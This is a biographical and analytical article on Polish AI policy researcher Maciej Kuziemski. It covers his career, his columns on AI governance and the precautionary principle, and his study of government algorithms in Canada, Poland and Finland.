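# Maciej Kuziemski: career and work on AI policy

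## Who is Maciej Kuziemski, and what posts did he hold before 2022?

Maciej Kuziemski is a Polish policy adviser and researcher who wrote about the governance of artificial intelligence (AI) between 2017 and 2020. He has since become managing director of Philanthropy for Impact, an initiative that supports democracy in Central Europe. He comes up in discussions of AI policy mainly because of three columns he wrote for Project Syndicate, which distributes commentary to newspapers around the world, and *AI governance in the public sector* (2020), a paper on governments' use of AI that he wrote with Gianluca Misuraca for the journal *Telecommunications Policy*.

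AI governance means the laws, standards and institutions that steer how people build and use AI. Automated decision-making means using software to make, or largely determine, decisions about people, such as who gets a visa or a place on a job-training course. According to the 2024 paper *Trust, trustworthiness and AI governance*, public authorities now use such software to process applications, predict risks, set sanctions and tell citizens the outcome.

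Most public information about Kuziemski's career comes from short biographical notes on the websites of institutions that hosted him. People usually supply such notes themselves, and his seldom give dates for his jobs. If a note has a publication date, any job it mentions had begun by then, and much of the chronology below is inferred this way.

### Education and early work

Kuziemski earned a bachelor's degree in politics from the University of Warsaw and a master's in public policy from the University of Oxford. None of his profiles gives his graduation years, but *Policy Leader Fellows 2017-2018*, a brochure from the European University Institute (EUI) in Florence, lists both degrees, so he had finished them by about autumn 2017. By then he had also received the John Lewis Fellowship from Humanity in Action, an educational organisation, and the Millennium Fellowship from the Atlantic Council,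 a foreign-policy think tank in Washington. An undated World Economic Forum author note, *Maciej Kuziemski*, describes him as both a public policy scholar at Oxford and a Millennium Fellow, which suggests that he won the Millennium Fellowship while at Oxford or soon after.

His most prominent early job was in Polish innovation policy. In July 2016 he interviewed the political scientist Jan Zielonka about European integration for the Green European Journal, whose author page, *Maciej Kuziemski*, lists him as chair of the Coalition for Polish Innovation (Koalicja na rzecz Polskich Innowacji, also translated as "Coalition for Polish Innovations"). The coalition brought companies together with public funders and business associations. According to *We are among founding members of Coalition for Polish Innovation*, by the law firm Wardyński & Partners, it aimed to make the Polish economy more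 innovative and help the research and development sector grow. The firm undertook to coordinate a working group on regulations. Other founders included Intel, the consultancy PwC, the Foundation for Polish Science and the National Centre for Research and Development, a state funding agency.

According to the business site Link to Poland, the coalition's members planned to commission research on Poland's innovative potential and on conditions for start-ups, and to encourage scientists and businesses to talk to each other. They also hoped to attract investors and interest young people in technical careers. Neither account mentions AI or names any individual founders, so the claim that Kuziemski co-founded the coalition rests on his own profiles, the earliest of which is Aspen Institute Central Europe's *Maciej Kuziemski* (2018). The claim is plausible, since he was chairing the organisation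 in 2016.

He had stepped down by the time he went to Florence, as the EUI wrote in the past tense that he had "headed a multi-stakeholder policy network", almost certainly this one. The coalition continued without him, and in December 2024 it launched a programme to pair business leaders with Polish scientists, ten of them in the pilot round. The corporate partners included Google, Intel and Orange, according to the Koalicja na rzecz Polskich Innowacji press release *Startuje „Science Leaders Board”* (2024).

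Also before September 2017, Kuziemski managed democracy-assistance programmes in Burma. Democracy assistance is foreign support for what competitive politics depends on, such as election bodies, parties, independent media and civic groups. It is unclear which of these he worked with, who employed him or how long he stayed. The Atlantic Council's undated profile, *Maciej Kuziemski*, refers only to "aid programs in Burma", and the biographical notes he used from 2022 onward omit the job.

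Alongside this paid work, he sat on the boards of two organisations in Poland, the nonprofit publishing house Res Publica and Kuchnia Konfliktu ("Conflict Kitchen"), a social enterprise that helps refugees. He later listed Kuchnia Konfliktu among the organisations he had co-founded. Before he had any research post, he was also writing for a general readership in the Polish daily *Gazeta Wyborcza* and the online magazines *Eurozine* and *Quartz*.

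### Advisory roles

By August 2018, when Aspen Institute Central Europe last edited its profile of him, Kuziemski had advised the Chancellery of the Prime Minister of Poland, the European Parliament, and the UK Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy. A year earlier, the EUI had described his advisory work as service to "the cabinet minister and member of the parliament", without giving a name or country for either. The two descriptions probably overlap. The minister may have worked from the Chancellery, which supports the Polish prime minister and cabinet, and the parliamentarian may have sat in the European Parliament, but the EUI's wording is too vague to match them with any confidence.

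The EUI's brochure does not list Kuziemski's British post. The British government created the department in July 2016, so he worked there sometime between that month and August 2018. He could have held the post before his year in Florence or during it.

None of his profiles lists a subject for any of these three roles, so what he advised on is unknown. The names of the institutions do not narrow it down much. The British department dealt with energy, company law and research funding as well as industrial strategy, and an adviser in a parliament may work on whatever comes before a member's committees. There is no evidence that these jobs involved AI, although he was running an innovation network at around the same time and later became interested in AI.

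Two later notes add the European Commission and the Ditchley Foundation to the list of bodies he advised. Humanity in Action's *Maciej Kuziemski* (2022), from November 2022, lists them alongside the British and Polish governments. The Global Diplomacy Lab, an international network that closed at the end of 2024, used nearly identical words. Both notes leave out the European Parliament, so the Commission work may be a separate job he took on after August 2018 or a looser description of his earlier work in Brussels. Neither organisation gave a date or topic for the Commission work.

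Project Syndicate's author page, *Maciej Kuziemski*, describes him as "data program adviser" at Ditchley, a British foundation that holds invitation-only conferences on international affairs at a country house in Oxfordshire. This is his only advisory role with a subject in its title. The page is undated, but he probably held the post in about 2020, because his last column there came out on 24 April 2020 and such author lines tend to reflect a writer's job at the time of the latest piece.

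### Research posts in Florence, Sussex and Harvard

Kuziemski's first recorded job involving AI began on 1 September 2017, when he became a Policy Leader Fellow at the EUI's School of Transnational Governance for twelve months. He had published his first column on AI that May. The fellowship, which some profiles call the Young Policy Leaders Fellowship, brought people with practical experience of politics and policy into a university. The brochure for his year lists fourteen fellows, including the deputy secretary general of South Sudan's government, an International Monetary Fund economist, and Rui Tavares, a former member of the European Parliament who had been its rapporteur on fundamental rights in Hungary. Kuziemski was the only one with a project on AI, and the others had shorter stays of three to ten months.

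That project was to examine "policy frameworks and institutional responses supporting the development of beneficial AI". "Beneficial AI" was a common phrase at the time for AI that serves human interests broadly, rather than just performing its task well. The EUI's brochure describes the plan but not what came of it. His second AI column, on the use of the precautionary principle, appeared during the fellowship, in May 2018.

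By August 2018 he was also a doctoral researcher at the University of Sussex's Science Policy Research Unit, which studies how science and innovation relate to public policy. He spent the academic year 2018-19 as a visiting research fellow at the Harvard Kennedy School's Program on Science, Technology and Society. His funding came from Fulbright-Schuman, a scheme that the US State Department and the European Commission fund jointly. The Harvard program takes a small number of fellows each year, who pursue their own research and receive advanced training in science and technology studies, the field that examines how science and technology shape society and are shaped by it.

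Kuziemski's entry in *Past Fellows*, from the Program on Science, Technology and Society at Harvard, gives the fullest description of his doctorate. He was studying "sociotechnical imaginaries of algorithms" and their influence on the public sector in the United States and the United Kingdom. At Harvard he was to study the US government's own use of algorithms. The University of Haifa's *Maciej Kuziemski* reproduces this text without indicating his connection to Haifa.

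A sociotechnical imaginary is a vision of a desirable future that many people in a country or institution share and expect science and technology to bring about. Sheila Jasanoff, who founded the Harvard programme, developed the idea with Sang-Hyun Kim, a postdoctoral fellow there from 2007 to 2009, in a project that compared science and technology policy across countries. Researchers using the idea compare governments that have access to much the same technology but handle it differently, and look for part of the explanation in what officials and citizens think the technology is for. In their study of nuclear power, Jasanoff and Kim found that the American state presented itself as the responsible regulator of a technology that might run out of control, while the dominant vision in South Korea was of nuclear power as a means of national development.

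Kuziemski proposed to do something similar for algorithms. That would mean finding out what American and British officials expected algorithms to do for government, then tracing how those expectations affected what public bodies did. The second step is harder because it requires evidence from inside an agency. A researcher can learn fairly well what officials expect from public strategy papers and speeches, but these don't show whether those expectations changed which system an agency bought or how its staff treated a claimant.

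He does not appear to have completed the doctorate. His biographical notes at Humanity in Action (2022) and the Global Diplomacy Lab list only the Warsaw and Oxford degrees. Both describe his time at Harvard and the EUI as "independent research", and neither mentions Sussex. People who hold a doctorate normally include it in such notes, so he most likely left without the degree, though it is unclear why or when between 2019 and 2022. Some of the research may have been published in his 2020 paper with Misuraca, which covers a related subject.

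### Status at the Berkman Klein Center

Kuziemski was an affiliate of the Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society, a Harvard research centre separate from the Kennedy School programme, though writers often describe him as a fellow. The centre listed its fellows, faculty associates and affiliates separately when it announced its 2019-2020 community. Kuziemski was one of the 22 new affiliates and was not among the 19 incoming or 11 returning fellows. The centre's 2020-2021 announcement lists him as a returning affiliate.

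Fellows and affiliates differed mainly in where they worked. The centre expected fellows to work mostly in Cambridge, Massachusetts, alongside its faculty, students and staff, while affiliates and faculty associates took part from institutions around the world. Affiliates were still members of the community, and the centre expected them to participate actively. Location mattered less in autumn 2020, when the pandemic moved the whole programme online for a term.

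Of the Berkman Klein Center's 19 new fellows in 2019-2020, 13 returned the following year as affiliates, including Julia Reda, a former member of the European Parliament. An affiliate in one year may therefore have been a fellow in another. For Kuziemski, an earlier fellowship is very unlikely, because the 2019 announcement lists him as a newcomer, separately from people who already had ties to the centre. A later one is harder to rule out, because the centre kept open the option of appointing more people during 2020-2021. But his undated profile on the centre's website does not call him a fellow, and Humanity in Action's 2022 note mentions the Kennedy School and the EUI but not the centre.

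The wrong title probably comes from confusing Kuziemski's two Harvard connections. He was a fellow in the Kennedy School programme in the year before he joined Berkman Klein, and the Atlantic Council's profile gives his position simply as "Fellow, Harvard Kennedy School".

In 2017 the EUI introduced him as a "policy entrepreneur", someone who puts time and effort into promoting particular policy ideas, and gave his field as the governance of emerging technologies. In his later Berkman Klein profile, he kept the label and added sustainability and civic empowerment to his interests. According to the profile, he was most excited by the overlap between automation and climate justice, which concerns who should bear the burdens of climate change and of the response to it.

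## What did he argue about AI in his newspaper columns?

Kuziemski published three columns on AI with Project Syndicate: *Democratizing Artificial Intelligence* in May 2017, *A Precautionary Approach to Artificial Intelligence* in May 2018 and *The False Promise of "Ethical AI"* in April 2020. In all of them he argued that companies had too much influence over the technology and public institutions too little, but he proposed a different remedy each time. In 2017 he wanted people to own their data. In 2018 he wanted governments to act before they had proof of harm, and in 2020 he wanted them to stop promoting voluntary ethics codes and enforce the law.

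### Data ownership (2017)

Kuziemski wrote the first column as a public policy scholar at Oxford. In the Asia Times version, he began with the internet, which he thought had disappointed people. He cited research from the London School of Economics as evidence that it had increased inequality, because educated people with high incomes gained most from it and multinational companies grew massively "while evading accountability". He thought AI could do the same, or could lift the world's poorest billion people out of poverty, depending on how societies managed it.

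He warned against two ways of thinking about new technology. One, which he attributed to Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company Alphabet, is to assume that technology has inherent properties that people don't understand and shouldn't interfere with. The other is to rely too heavily on historical analogies, a mistake he suspected the technology writer Evgeny Morozov of making. Kuziemski wanted an approach between the two, in which researchers from different disciplines share a vocabulary and policymakers consider technology, governance and ethics together.

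The column has little to do with public participation, despite its title. Government was the only party that Kuziemski named as missing. He welcomed two recent initiatives, the Partnership on AI and the Ethics and Governance of AI Fund, but wrote that they lacked "the necessary government involvement". He also argued that individuals, not major companies, should own the data they create, because developers need large sets of data on human activity to build AI.

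He did not explain how this would work. If owners could sell their data, many would probably sign it away in exchange for a service, as they already accept terms and conditions without reading them. A single person's record is worth very little to a developer that trains on millions, so individuals would have little bargaining power unless they negotiated as a group. Much data, such as messages and family photographs, also concerns several people. Kuziemski did not return to data ownership in the later columns.

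### The precautionary principle (2018)

The second column appeared during his fellowship in Florence. In the version that Gulf Times reprinted, he asked what leaders should do when they have hardly any facts. He divided scholars of AI into "singularitarians" and "presentists". He described singularitarians as accepting that AI threatens humanity's existence but thinking its benefits outweigh the danger. Presentists study more immediate problems, such as unfair or opaque decisions and the effect of automation on jobs.

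Kuziemski thought neither group had made its case. He wrote that singularitarians had failed to back up their calculation with convincing research. Against the presentists, he cited *MIT Technology Review*'s comparison of 19 major studies, whose forecasts of jobs destroyed worldwide ranged from 1.8 million to 2 billion. Some of the gap may come from studies looking at different years, but no government could have planned from such figures. His division of the field is less convincing, because it leaves out the people most likely to welcome a precautionary argument, those who think AI could be catastrophic and want to slow it down.

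He then classed AI as a "post-normal" problem, a term from the philosophers Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz, who in 1993 defined it as one "where facts are uncertain, values in dispute, stakes high, and decisions urgent". Regulators manage the risks of an ordinary new technology using researchers' estimates of how likely each bad outcome is. Nobody can supply those estimates in time for a post-normal problem, so Kuziemski concluded that policymakers could not wait for science. He proposed that governments rely on the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of scientific certainty is no excuse for failing to guard against serious harm.

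Others had already suggested this for AI. In 2017, the European Parliament passed a resolution calling for AI and robotics research to follow the precautionary principle. Castro and McLaughlin (2019) note this with disapproval in *Ten Ways the Precautionary Principle Undermines Progress in Artificial Intelligence*.

Kuziemski gave three reasons for extending the principle to AI. He had complained that most AI policy came from the Global North, and he expected the principle to give weaker voices more influence in debates that corporate interests dominated. He also thought it would shift the "burden of responsibility" to the creators of algorithms, for example by requiring them to explain how their systems reach decisions. Finally, he argued that it would make companies and governments consider several options, which would draw attention to neglected issues such as AI's environmental impact.

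### Does the principle put the burden on developers?

Kuziemski traced the principle to the 1992 Rio agreements and to one of the EU's founding treaties. Under Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992), a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason for postponing "cost-effective measures to prevent environmental degradation" where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage". Kuziemski's summary is broader because he left out the conditions about seriousness and cost, and added human health.

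EU practice supports the addition. The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) acknowledges that the treaty prescribes the principle only for the environment, but applies it to human, animal and plant health as well. Most of Kuziemski's worries about AI, such as job losses and opaque decisions, concern neither the environment nor health. Applying the principle to them extends it further, and he offered little argument for doing so beyond the general claim that AI is a post-normal problem.

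Principle 15 also does not specify who should produce the evidence, so a government could comply by paying for its own tests. The idea that developers should carry the burden of proof comes from a stronger version, the Wingspread statement, which scientists, philosophers, lawyers and activists signed in Wisconsin in 1998.

European institutions have been reluctant to go that far. Most experts agree that the precautionary principle does not call for reversing the burden of proof, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2015). The Commission wrote that placing the burden on producers "cannot be made a general rule". Some producers already carry it because they need approval before selling their products. EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle*, an official summary of EU policy, gives medicines, pesticides and food additives as examples. For other products, the authorities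 decide case by case whether the producer carries the burden.

The Rio wording therefore does not support a general duty on developers to prove that their systems are safe. Kuziemski may not have meant one, since he wrote of responsibility rather than proof, and his example, explaining decisions, is a much lighter demand. The Commission also wanted precautionary measures to assign responsibility for producing the missing evidence. Assigning it to AI developers makes practical sense because they hold the training data and test results, and outsiders have to ask for access. But that reason does not depend on the precautionary principle.

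His other two reasons have more support in the official texts. The Commission tells authorities to involve all interested parties as early as possible and to weigh the costs and benefits of both action and inaction. Principle 10 of the Rio Declaration calls for citizens to take part in environmental decisions. But technology companies are also interested parties, and they can afford to send more people to a consultation than charities can.

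### Objections to precaution

Kuziemski mentioned that the precautionary principle had detractors, and answered that a lack of evidence of harm is not evidence of a lack of harm. That is true, but it does not address their main complaint, that restrictions can also do harm. According to Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching site at the University of Texas, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls the principle "hopelessly vague" about how much precaution to take. He also thinks it is incoherent, because its supporters count the harm a technology might do but overlook the harm of going without it. Ethics Unwrapped gives AI's contribution to vaccine development as an example of what regulation might hold back.

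Castro and McLaughlin made a similar case at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank in Washington. They cite research suggesting that genetically modified crops could have saved thousands of lives in African countries that delayed approving them. For AI they recommend an "innovation principle", under which governments encourage new technology and write targeted rules if problems occur. But they accept precaution for nuclear power, because a mistake there could be catastrophic.

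The cost condition Kuziemski left out would have helped his argument here, since a regulator cannot judge whether a measure is cost-effective without counting the benefits it would prevent. Kaivanto, an economist at Lancaster University, develops this point into a model in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* (2025). The paper cites Kuziemski's column among the calls for precaution and presents Castro and McLaughlin's report as a response to such calls, though the report's endnotes do not mention Kuziemski.

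In Kaivanto's model, a regulator can err by restricting a harmless technology or by allowing a harmful one. The regulator multiplies the cost of wrongly restricting by the probability that the technology is harmless, and the cost of wrongly allowing by the probability that it is harmful, then divides the first result by the second. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a system is harmful, that wrongly restricting it would cost 5 and that wrongly allowing it would cost 100. The expected costs are 4.5 and 10, so the ratio is 0.45. If the available science offers no way to tell harmful systems from harmless ones, the regulator should restrict when the ratio is below one and allow when it is above one. With better evidence, it often makes sense to wait and monitor instead.

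Kaivanto concludes that moderate versions of the precautionary and innovation principles are compatible, because both follow from the same calculation. The model also strengthens Kuziemski's argument. If the evidence about AI was as poor as he believed in 2018, a regulator had grounds to restrict it wherever the expected loss from wrongly allowing it was higher than the expected loss from wrongly restricting it. But the regulator must first choose a specific restriction and estimate the loss from each mistake, and Kaivanto expects interest groups to fight over those estimates.

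General-purpose models make such estimates even harder because their developers cannot list every use in advance. The same language model can draft a letter, write software or advise a patient. In *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024), written for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, Bronwyn Howell argues that frameworks based on the precautionary principle were designed for older "big data" systems and fit generative models badly. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty* (2024), Howell adds that risk-management regulation cannot prevent harms that nobody can foresee. Howell regards some harm as inevitable while society learns, and prefers rules for particular uses.

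This objection is strong against laws that sort AI systems by their expected risk, but weaker against Kuziemski, who recommended precaution specifically when nobody can calculate the risk. Waiting to write rules for each use means accepting that some harms will happen first, which is reasonable only if those harms are likely to be small or reversible.

A regulator could instead examine the model itself, without a full list of its uses. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes how this might work for the most capable systems. Before a large training run, the developer would submit a structured case that the run was acceptably safe, as companies must when they build and operate nuclear power plants. The case would cover the model's expected capabilities and risks, information security and plans for testing. It could not rule out surprises, and *Frontier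 AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) describes the major risks of such systems as difficult to anticipate fully or constrain in advance. Such a check seems better than waiting when the most powerful models could cause severe harm, but Howell's approach makes more sense for everyday applications.

### The critique of "ethical AI" (2020)

In the third column, Kuziemski discussed "ethical AI", which governments were pursuing in place of regulation. By this he meant voluntary principles and technical fairness fixes, promoted by bodies as different as the European Commission and the US Department of Defense. Governments, he wrote in Project Syndicate, wanted to limit surveillance, discrimination and wrongful decisions, but they were short of money and also wanted the savings that automation promised. Voluntary ethics let them respond to public concern without giving up those savings.

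He thought companies benefited even more, because they could present themselves as socially responsible while regulation stayed lax. A company that breaks its own ethics code may be embarrassed, but the code alone doesn't allow a regulator to fine it or entitle the people it harms to compensation.

Kuziemski objected to "algorithmic fairness" because it turns political disputes into technical ones. Developers who pursue it adjust a system's data or software until the results meet some standard of fairness. For example, a welfare agency's software might wrongly flag members of one ethnic group for fraud more often than others. The agency could retrain the software until the error rates matched, then call it fair. Claimants might still object to software scoring them at all, or want the money spent on finding people who are not receiving benefits they are owed. Kuziemski feared that such systems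 would gain a reputation for objectivity and that their decisions would have "law-like effects", with little opportunity for redress.

Some of his evidence came from the Berkman Klein Center's review of about 50 sets of AI principles. He was then an affiliate of the center. The principles converged on eight themes, including privacy, accountability and fairness, but he noticed that they omitted power imbalances and climate change. He also cited criticism of the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI. One of its members, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, dismissed its guidelines as "ethical white-washing", and the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch asked who had the authority to define "trustworthy AI".

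This is good evidence that the principles were incomplete and disputed, but it does not show that they protected companies from legislation. Kuziemski named no law that a government had abandoned or delayed because of them. In the United States, the Biden administration obtained voluntary assurances from AI companies in 2023, but these have "largely melted away", according to Ethics Unwrapped. In the EU, however, binding law followed the voluntary guidelines. Mark and Morison (2025), in *Governing AI Decision-Making*, treat the expert group's work and the Commission's white paper on AI as forerunners of the EU's AI Act. The Commission had published the white paper two months before Kuziemski's column, but he did not discuss it.

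He wanted policymakers to abandon "AI exceptionalism", the belief that AI needs its own standards, and to learn from how societies had handled earlier technologies. He wanted them to enforce existing laws more strictly and write detailed rules for specific contexts through democratic processes. This was a change of mind, or at least of emphasis, from 2017, when he wrote that AI would change "the boundaries and meaning of being human", and 2018, when he praised the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a professional body that writes voluntary standards, for its inclusive work on AI. His preference for context-specific rules was closer to Howell's position than to a general precautionary rule, but he was far more impatient than Howell for governments to act.

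### The case against wider participation

Kuziemski ended the 2020 column by hoping that citizens and users would break into the "closed circle" of AI ethicists. Himmelreich (2022), in *Against "Democratizing AI"*, opposes proposals of this kind, in which more people take part in more decisions about AI, from design to deployment. Himmelreich makes five objections:

- Wider participation does not answer a genuine demand for legitimacy.
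- It duplicates governance structures that already exist.
- It takes a lot of resources, which leads to injustices.
- It is morally short-sighted, so the public would overlook some problems and create others.
- It is the wrong response to the injustices that lead people to call for it.

Himmelreich would rather make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic. Like Sunstein and Howell, he is responding to a general view, which he attributes to "several authors", and not to Kuziemski in particular.

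Much of what Kuziemski proposed in 2020 is compatible with Himmelreich's view, especially stricter enforcement and rules with democratic backing. They differ on whether the people affected should help shape the rules directly. Himmelreich's point about resources is a serious problem for Kuziemski, because the groups he most wanted to include usually have the least time and money for consultations. But improving existing agencies will achieve little if governments do not want them to regulate, and Kuziemski suspected that many governments cared more about the savings.

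### How European law has moved since

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, replaced some of the voluntary commitments that Kuziemski criticised with legal duties. The Act sorts AI applications by risk. According to AEI, high-risk applications must pass rigorous testing before they go on the market, and their operators must then monitor them and report problems. Lower-risk applications face lighter disclosure rules. The Act also covers general-purpose models, and a code of practice from July 2025 sets out how developers can comply, according to *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026).

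Howell sees the Act as a product of the precautionary principle, but Kaivanto finds that the innovation principle also guided its development. The balance has since shifted further towards innovation. Mark and Morison found that the EU, the United States and China all began to soften their approach to regulation after 2024, despite having very different reasons for regulating AI.

An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026. It postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system, as the National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The amendment also tightened the law by banning apps that generate fake nude images of people. But the duties it delayed are closest to what Kuziemski asked for in 2018, because they require developers to produce evidence about a system before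 they sell it.

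## What did his study with Gianluca Misuraca find about governments' use of AI?

In *AI governance in the public sector* (2020), Kuziemski and Gianluca Misuraca studied governments as users of AI, whereas his columns mostly treated them as failing regulators. The two researchers examined immigration control in Canada, support for unemployed people in Poland and personalised digital services in Finland. They concluded that even a small system can help a state control its citizens, and called for a common way to assess the effects of such systems. Later research on the Polish case supports their conclusion about control but shows that the software was not AI.

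Misuraca worked on digital government at the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's in-house science service, whose repository lists the paper. An EU-funded contract covered part of the work, according to Université Laval's *Les effets de l'IA sur la gouvernance du secteur public*, a summary by a research chair in Quebec. The paper also supported AI Watch, a joint initiative of the JRC and the Commission's department for digital policy. This may be the Commission work that Kuziemski mentions in his later biographical notes. If so, he was doing research for the Commission at about the time he criticised its voluntary approach to AI ethics, since the paper came out in May 2020, a month after his last column.

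### Governing algorithms and governing by them

In *AI governance in the public sector*, Kuziemski and Misuraca described governments as caught in a "tragic double bind" because they have to "govern algorithms, while governing by algorithms". Governments have to protect citizens from harmful algorithms, but they also want to use algorithms to become more efficient.

These roles conflict because a government that finds fault with its own software may have to replace the system, reopen old decisions and rehire staff. A regulator inspecting a private company's product has no such reason to overlook faults.

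The authors also argued that, unlike the software governments had long used, algorithms create side effects that "rule-based programming lacks". A rule-based program follows instructions that people wrote in advance, while a machine-learning system derives its rules from data.

They reviewed documents and regulations and interviewed officials, service managers, public-sector entrepreneurs and academics. They sorted their findings into goals, drivers, obstacles and risks. Université Laval does not list visa applicants or jobseekers among the interviewees, so the study probably covers what institutions intended better than how people experienced the results.

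All three countries are democracies, where courts, journalists and campaigners can challenge a government's software. The cases otherwise have little in common, which helps in finding different kinds of harm but makes their causes hard to identify. If Canada and Poland had different problems, the cause could be the software, the law or the service.

### Immigration control in Canada

The Canadian case concerned automated tools for strengthening immigration control. Such tools might sort simple applications from complicated ones and leave an officer to decide them all, give the officer a risk rating that could influence the decision, or make the decision themselves. Canadian federal departments have rarely let software replace an official's judgement.

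Even so, researchers writing in Worldcrunch warned that the government was preparing to use these tools for more kinds of immigration decision. They had studied its public statements, records and draft policies, and feared that "highly vulnerable people" would face unjust or unlawful procedures.

Kuziemski and Misuraca saw the Canadian tools as helping the state judge which groups belonged in the political community. Most of the people affected cannot vote in Canada, so they have little political influence over how officials design the tools and depend on lawyers, researchers and campaigners to find problems. Université Laval reports that Kuziemski and Misuraca considered such outside scrutiny crucial in both Canada and Poland.

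Canada did have rules for these systems, in its 2019 Directive on Automated Decision-Making. Infantino and Bussani (2025), in *The Law of the Algorithmic State in Central and Eastern Europe*, describe the directive as modelled on the EU's data protection law and close to the values of administrative law, which include giving people reasons for a decision and a chance to contest it.

A prominent dispute over Chinook, a tool used in Canadian immigration, came too late for the paper to cover. In 2020 and 2021, journalists, lawyers and academics noticed an unusual rise in refusals of French-speaking Africans seeking to come to Quebec. *AI statecraft heating‑up*, a study of Chinook by Chartier-Edwards, Blottiere and Roberge, describes the reasons given as standardised and sometimes "nonsensical". The pattern does not prove that software caused the refusals, since there was already evidence of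 systemic racism in the immigration department.

### One jobseeker in Poland

Poland began profiling unemployed people in 2014. Preparations had started in 2012, when more than two million people were out of work and job centres had little to offer them. In 2011, fewer than 13% of registered unemployed people had received training, subsidised work or similar help. About 90% of those registered belonged to a group that the law treated as a priority, so staff had little legal guidance on whom to choose.

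The labour ministry responded with a questionnaire of 24 questions. The software filled in eight answers, such as age, sex and education, from existing records, and a case-worker entered the other 16 during an interview. Each answer scored between 0 and 8 points, and a higher total supposedly meant that the person was less employable. The points below come from *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?* by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, and the jobseeker is an invented 52-year-old woman.

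| Her record and answers | Points | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 50 or over | 5 | 5 |
| Female | 1 | 6 |
| Lower-secondary education or less | 8 | 14 |
| Out of work for at least 24 months | 6 | 20 |
| Lives in a village far from employers | 5 | 25 |
| Registered mainly to get health insurance | 4 | 29 |
| Would not register if she had other insurance | 4 | 33 |
| Thinks the job centre should find her work | 7 | 40 |
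| Has not prepared a job application in the past month | 4 | 44 |
| Cannot say when she could start work | 8 | 52 |
| Is not prepared to do anything to improve her chances | 8 | 60 |

More than 22 points put a person in profile II, and more than 59 in profile III. If her other 13 answers score nothing, she lands in profile III by one point. A man with the same answers would score 59 and stay in profile II. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur (2025) explain in *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* that the real calculation had another step. The software kept separate sums for how remote a person's chances of work were and how willing they were to take a job, and multiplied each by a coefficient. Adding up the points by hand therefore shows how the scoring worked, but would not always give the official result.

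In profile II, she could have applied for training, an apprenticeship or money to start a business, but would have risked sanctions if she did not cooperate. Profile III excluded her from all the regular programmes, and the alternatives, outsourced services and optional schemes, hardly existed in practice. However, she no longer had to look for work and kept her free health insurance. This suited her if she only wanted insurance, but not if she later wanted training. Between 300,000 and 400,000 other people a year were in the same group.

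Case-workers could overrule the software but had to give a reason, and they changed fewer than 4% of profiles. Some had already influenced the result through the answers they entered, so the low figure doesn't mean they almost always deferred to the software.

### What the score concealed

The woman could not have found out how the scoring worked because the ministry kept it secret, arguing that unemployed people would cheat if they knew the formula. An online newspaper published a leaked copy of the questionnaire in 2014, and the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish watchdog, later won a court case for access to the algorithm.

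The documents showed that the ministry had decided the size of each group in advance. It adjusted the formula until about 20% of people fell into profile I, 60% into profile II and 20% into profile III. In 2015 it quietly changed the target to 15%, 70% and 15%, which it expected to affect the classification of more than a tenth of unemployed people. The same answers could therefore lead to a different profile a year later. The 2025 study cites *Czy algorytmy wprowadzają w błąd?*, in which Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska report that the ministry did no statistical work to find out what help people needed or how likely they were to find a job.

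Kuziemski and Misuraca concluded that the system ranked citizens by whether they were a "good investment". The quotas support this conclusion, because the ministry was rationing scarce help and the score made its choices look like measurements of individuals.

The formula also went beyond the law. When case-workers asked jobseekers what they would do to improve their chances, willingness to work without a contract counted as a good attitude, although Polish labour law requires written terms. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur found that officials had a first version of the algorithm ready in January 2013, more than a year before parliament passed the law it was supposed to implement. Some of the algorithm's designers saw it as a way around legal duties that they thought jobseekers exploited.

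Poland's ombudsman, the Commissioner for Human Rights, challenged the scheme in an application to the Constitutional Tribunal, objecting that the law let job centres use personal data without proper safeguards. The tribunal ruled against the profiling rules on 6 June 2018 (*The management of assistance intended for the unemployed*, K 53/16), and the government scrapped profiling in 2019. GISWatch, a publication on technology and human rights, calls this a successful human rights intervention.

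The victory was narrow, because the tribunal objected mainly that a minister's regulation, not an act of parliament, listed the data that job centres could use. Parliament could have fixed this by moving the list into the act, without changing any scores. According to the Polish chapter of *The Law of the Algorithmic State in Central and Eastern Europe*, by Tereszkiewicz, Namysłowska and colleagues, the tribunal also criticised the lack of any appeal against a profile.

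### Was the Polish system AI?

Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur write that Kuziemski and Misuraca mistook a simple rule-based system for AI, and they blame official secrecy for the confusion. That explanation is generous to Kuziemski and Misuraca, because the questionnaire had leaked six years before their paper came out and Panoptykon had won its case in 2016.

The paper's loose terminology probably contributed. It used "artificial intelligence", "machine learning" and "automated decision-making" as synonyms, according to Université Laval. Yet it adopted the European Commission's definition of AI, which required a system to analyse its environment and act with some autonomy. The Polish software hardly fits that definition, since it added up points that civil servants had chosen.

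The mistake undermines part of the argument. If algorithms are dangerous because of side effects that rule-based programs lack, a rule-based program cannot be an example of that danger. The conclusion about power still holds. Polish officials needed only a questionnaire and some arithmetic to hide a decision about who should get help, so a law limited to machine learning would not have covered them.

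*Political ideology shapes support for the use of AI in policy-making*, published in October 2024, makes the same error. It describes Poland as using AI to recommend how to allocate resources for employment, although the government had abandoned the system five years earlier.

### Personalised services in Finland

The Finnish case was probably AuroraAI, a national programme to offer citizens "tailored and timely services" for different situations in life. In *Governing Ethical AI Transformation*, Leikas, Johri and colleagues (2022) studied how AuroraAI's developers worked with the public and others on ethical questions. Some of them worked for Finland's finance ministry or its population data agency, so the paper is partly an account from inside the government.

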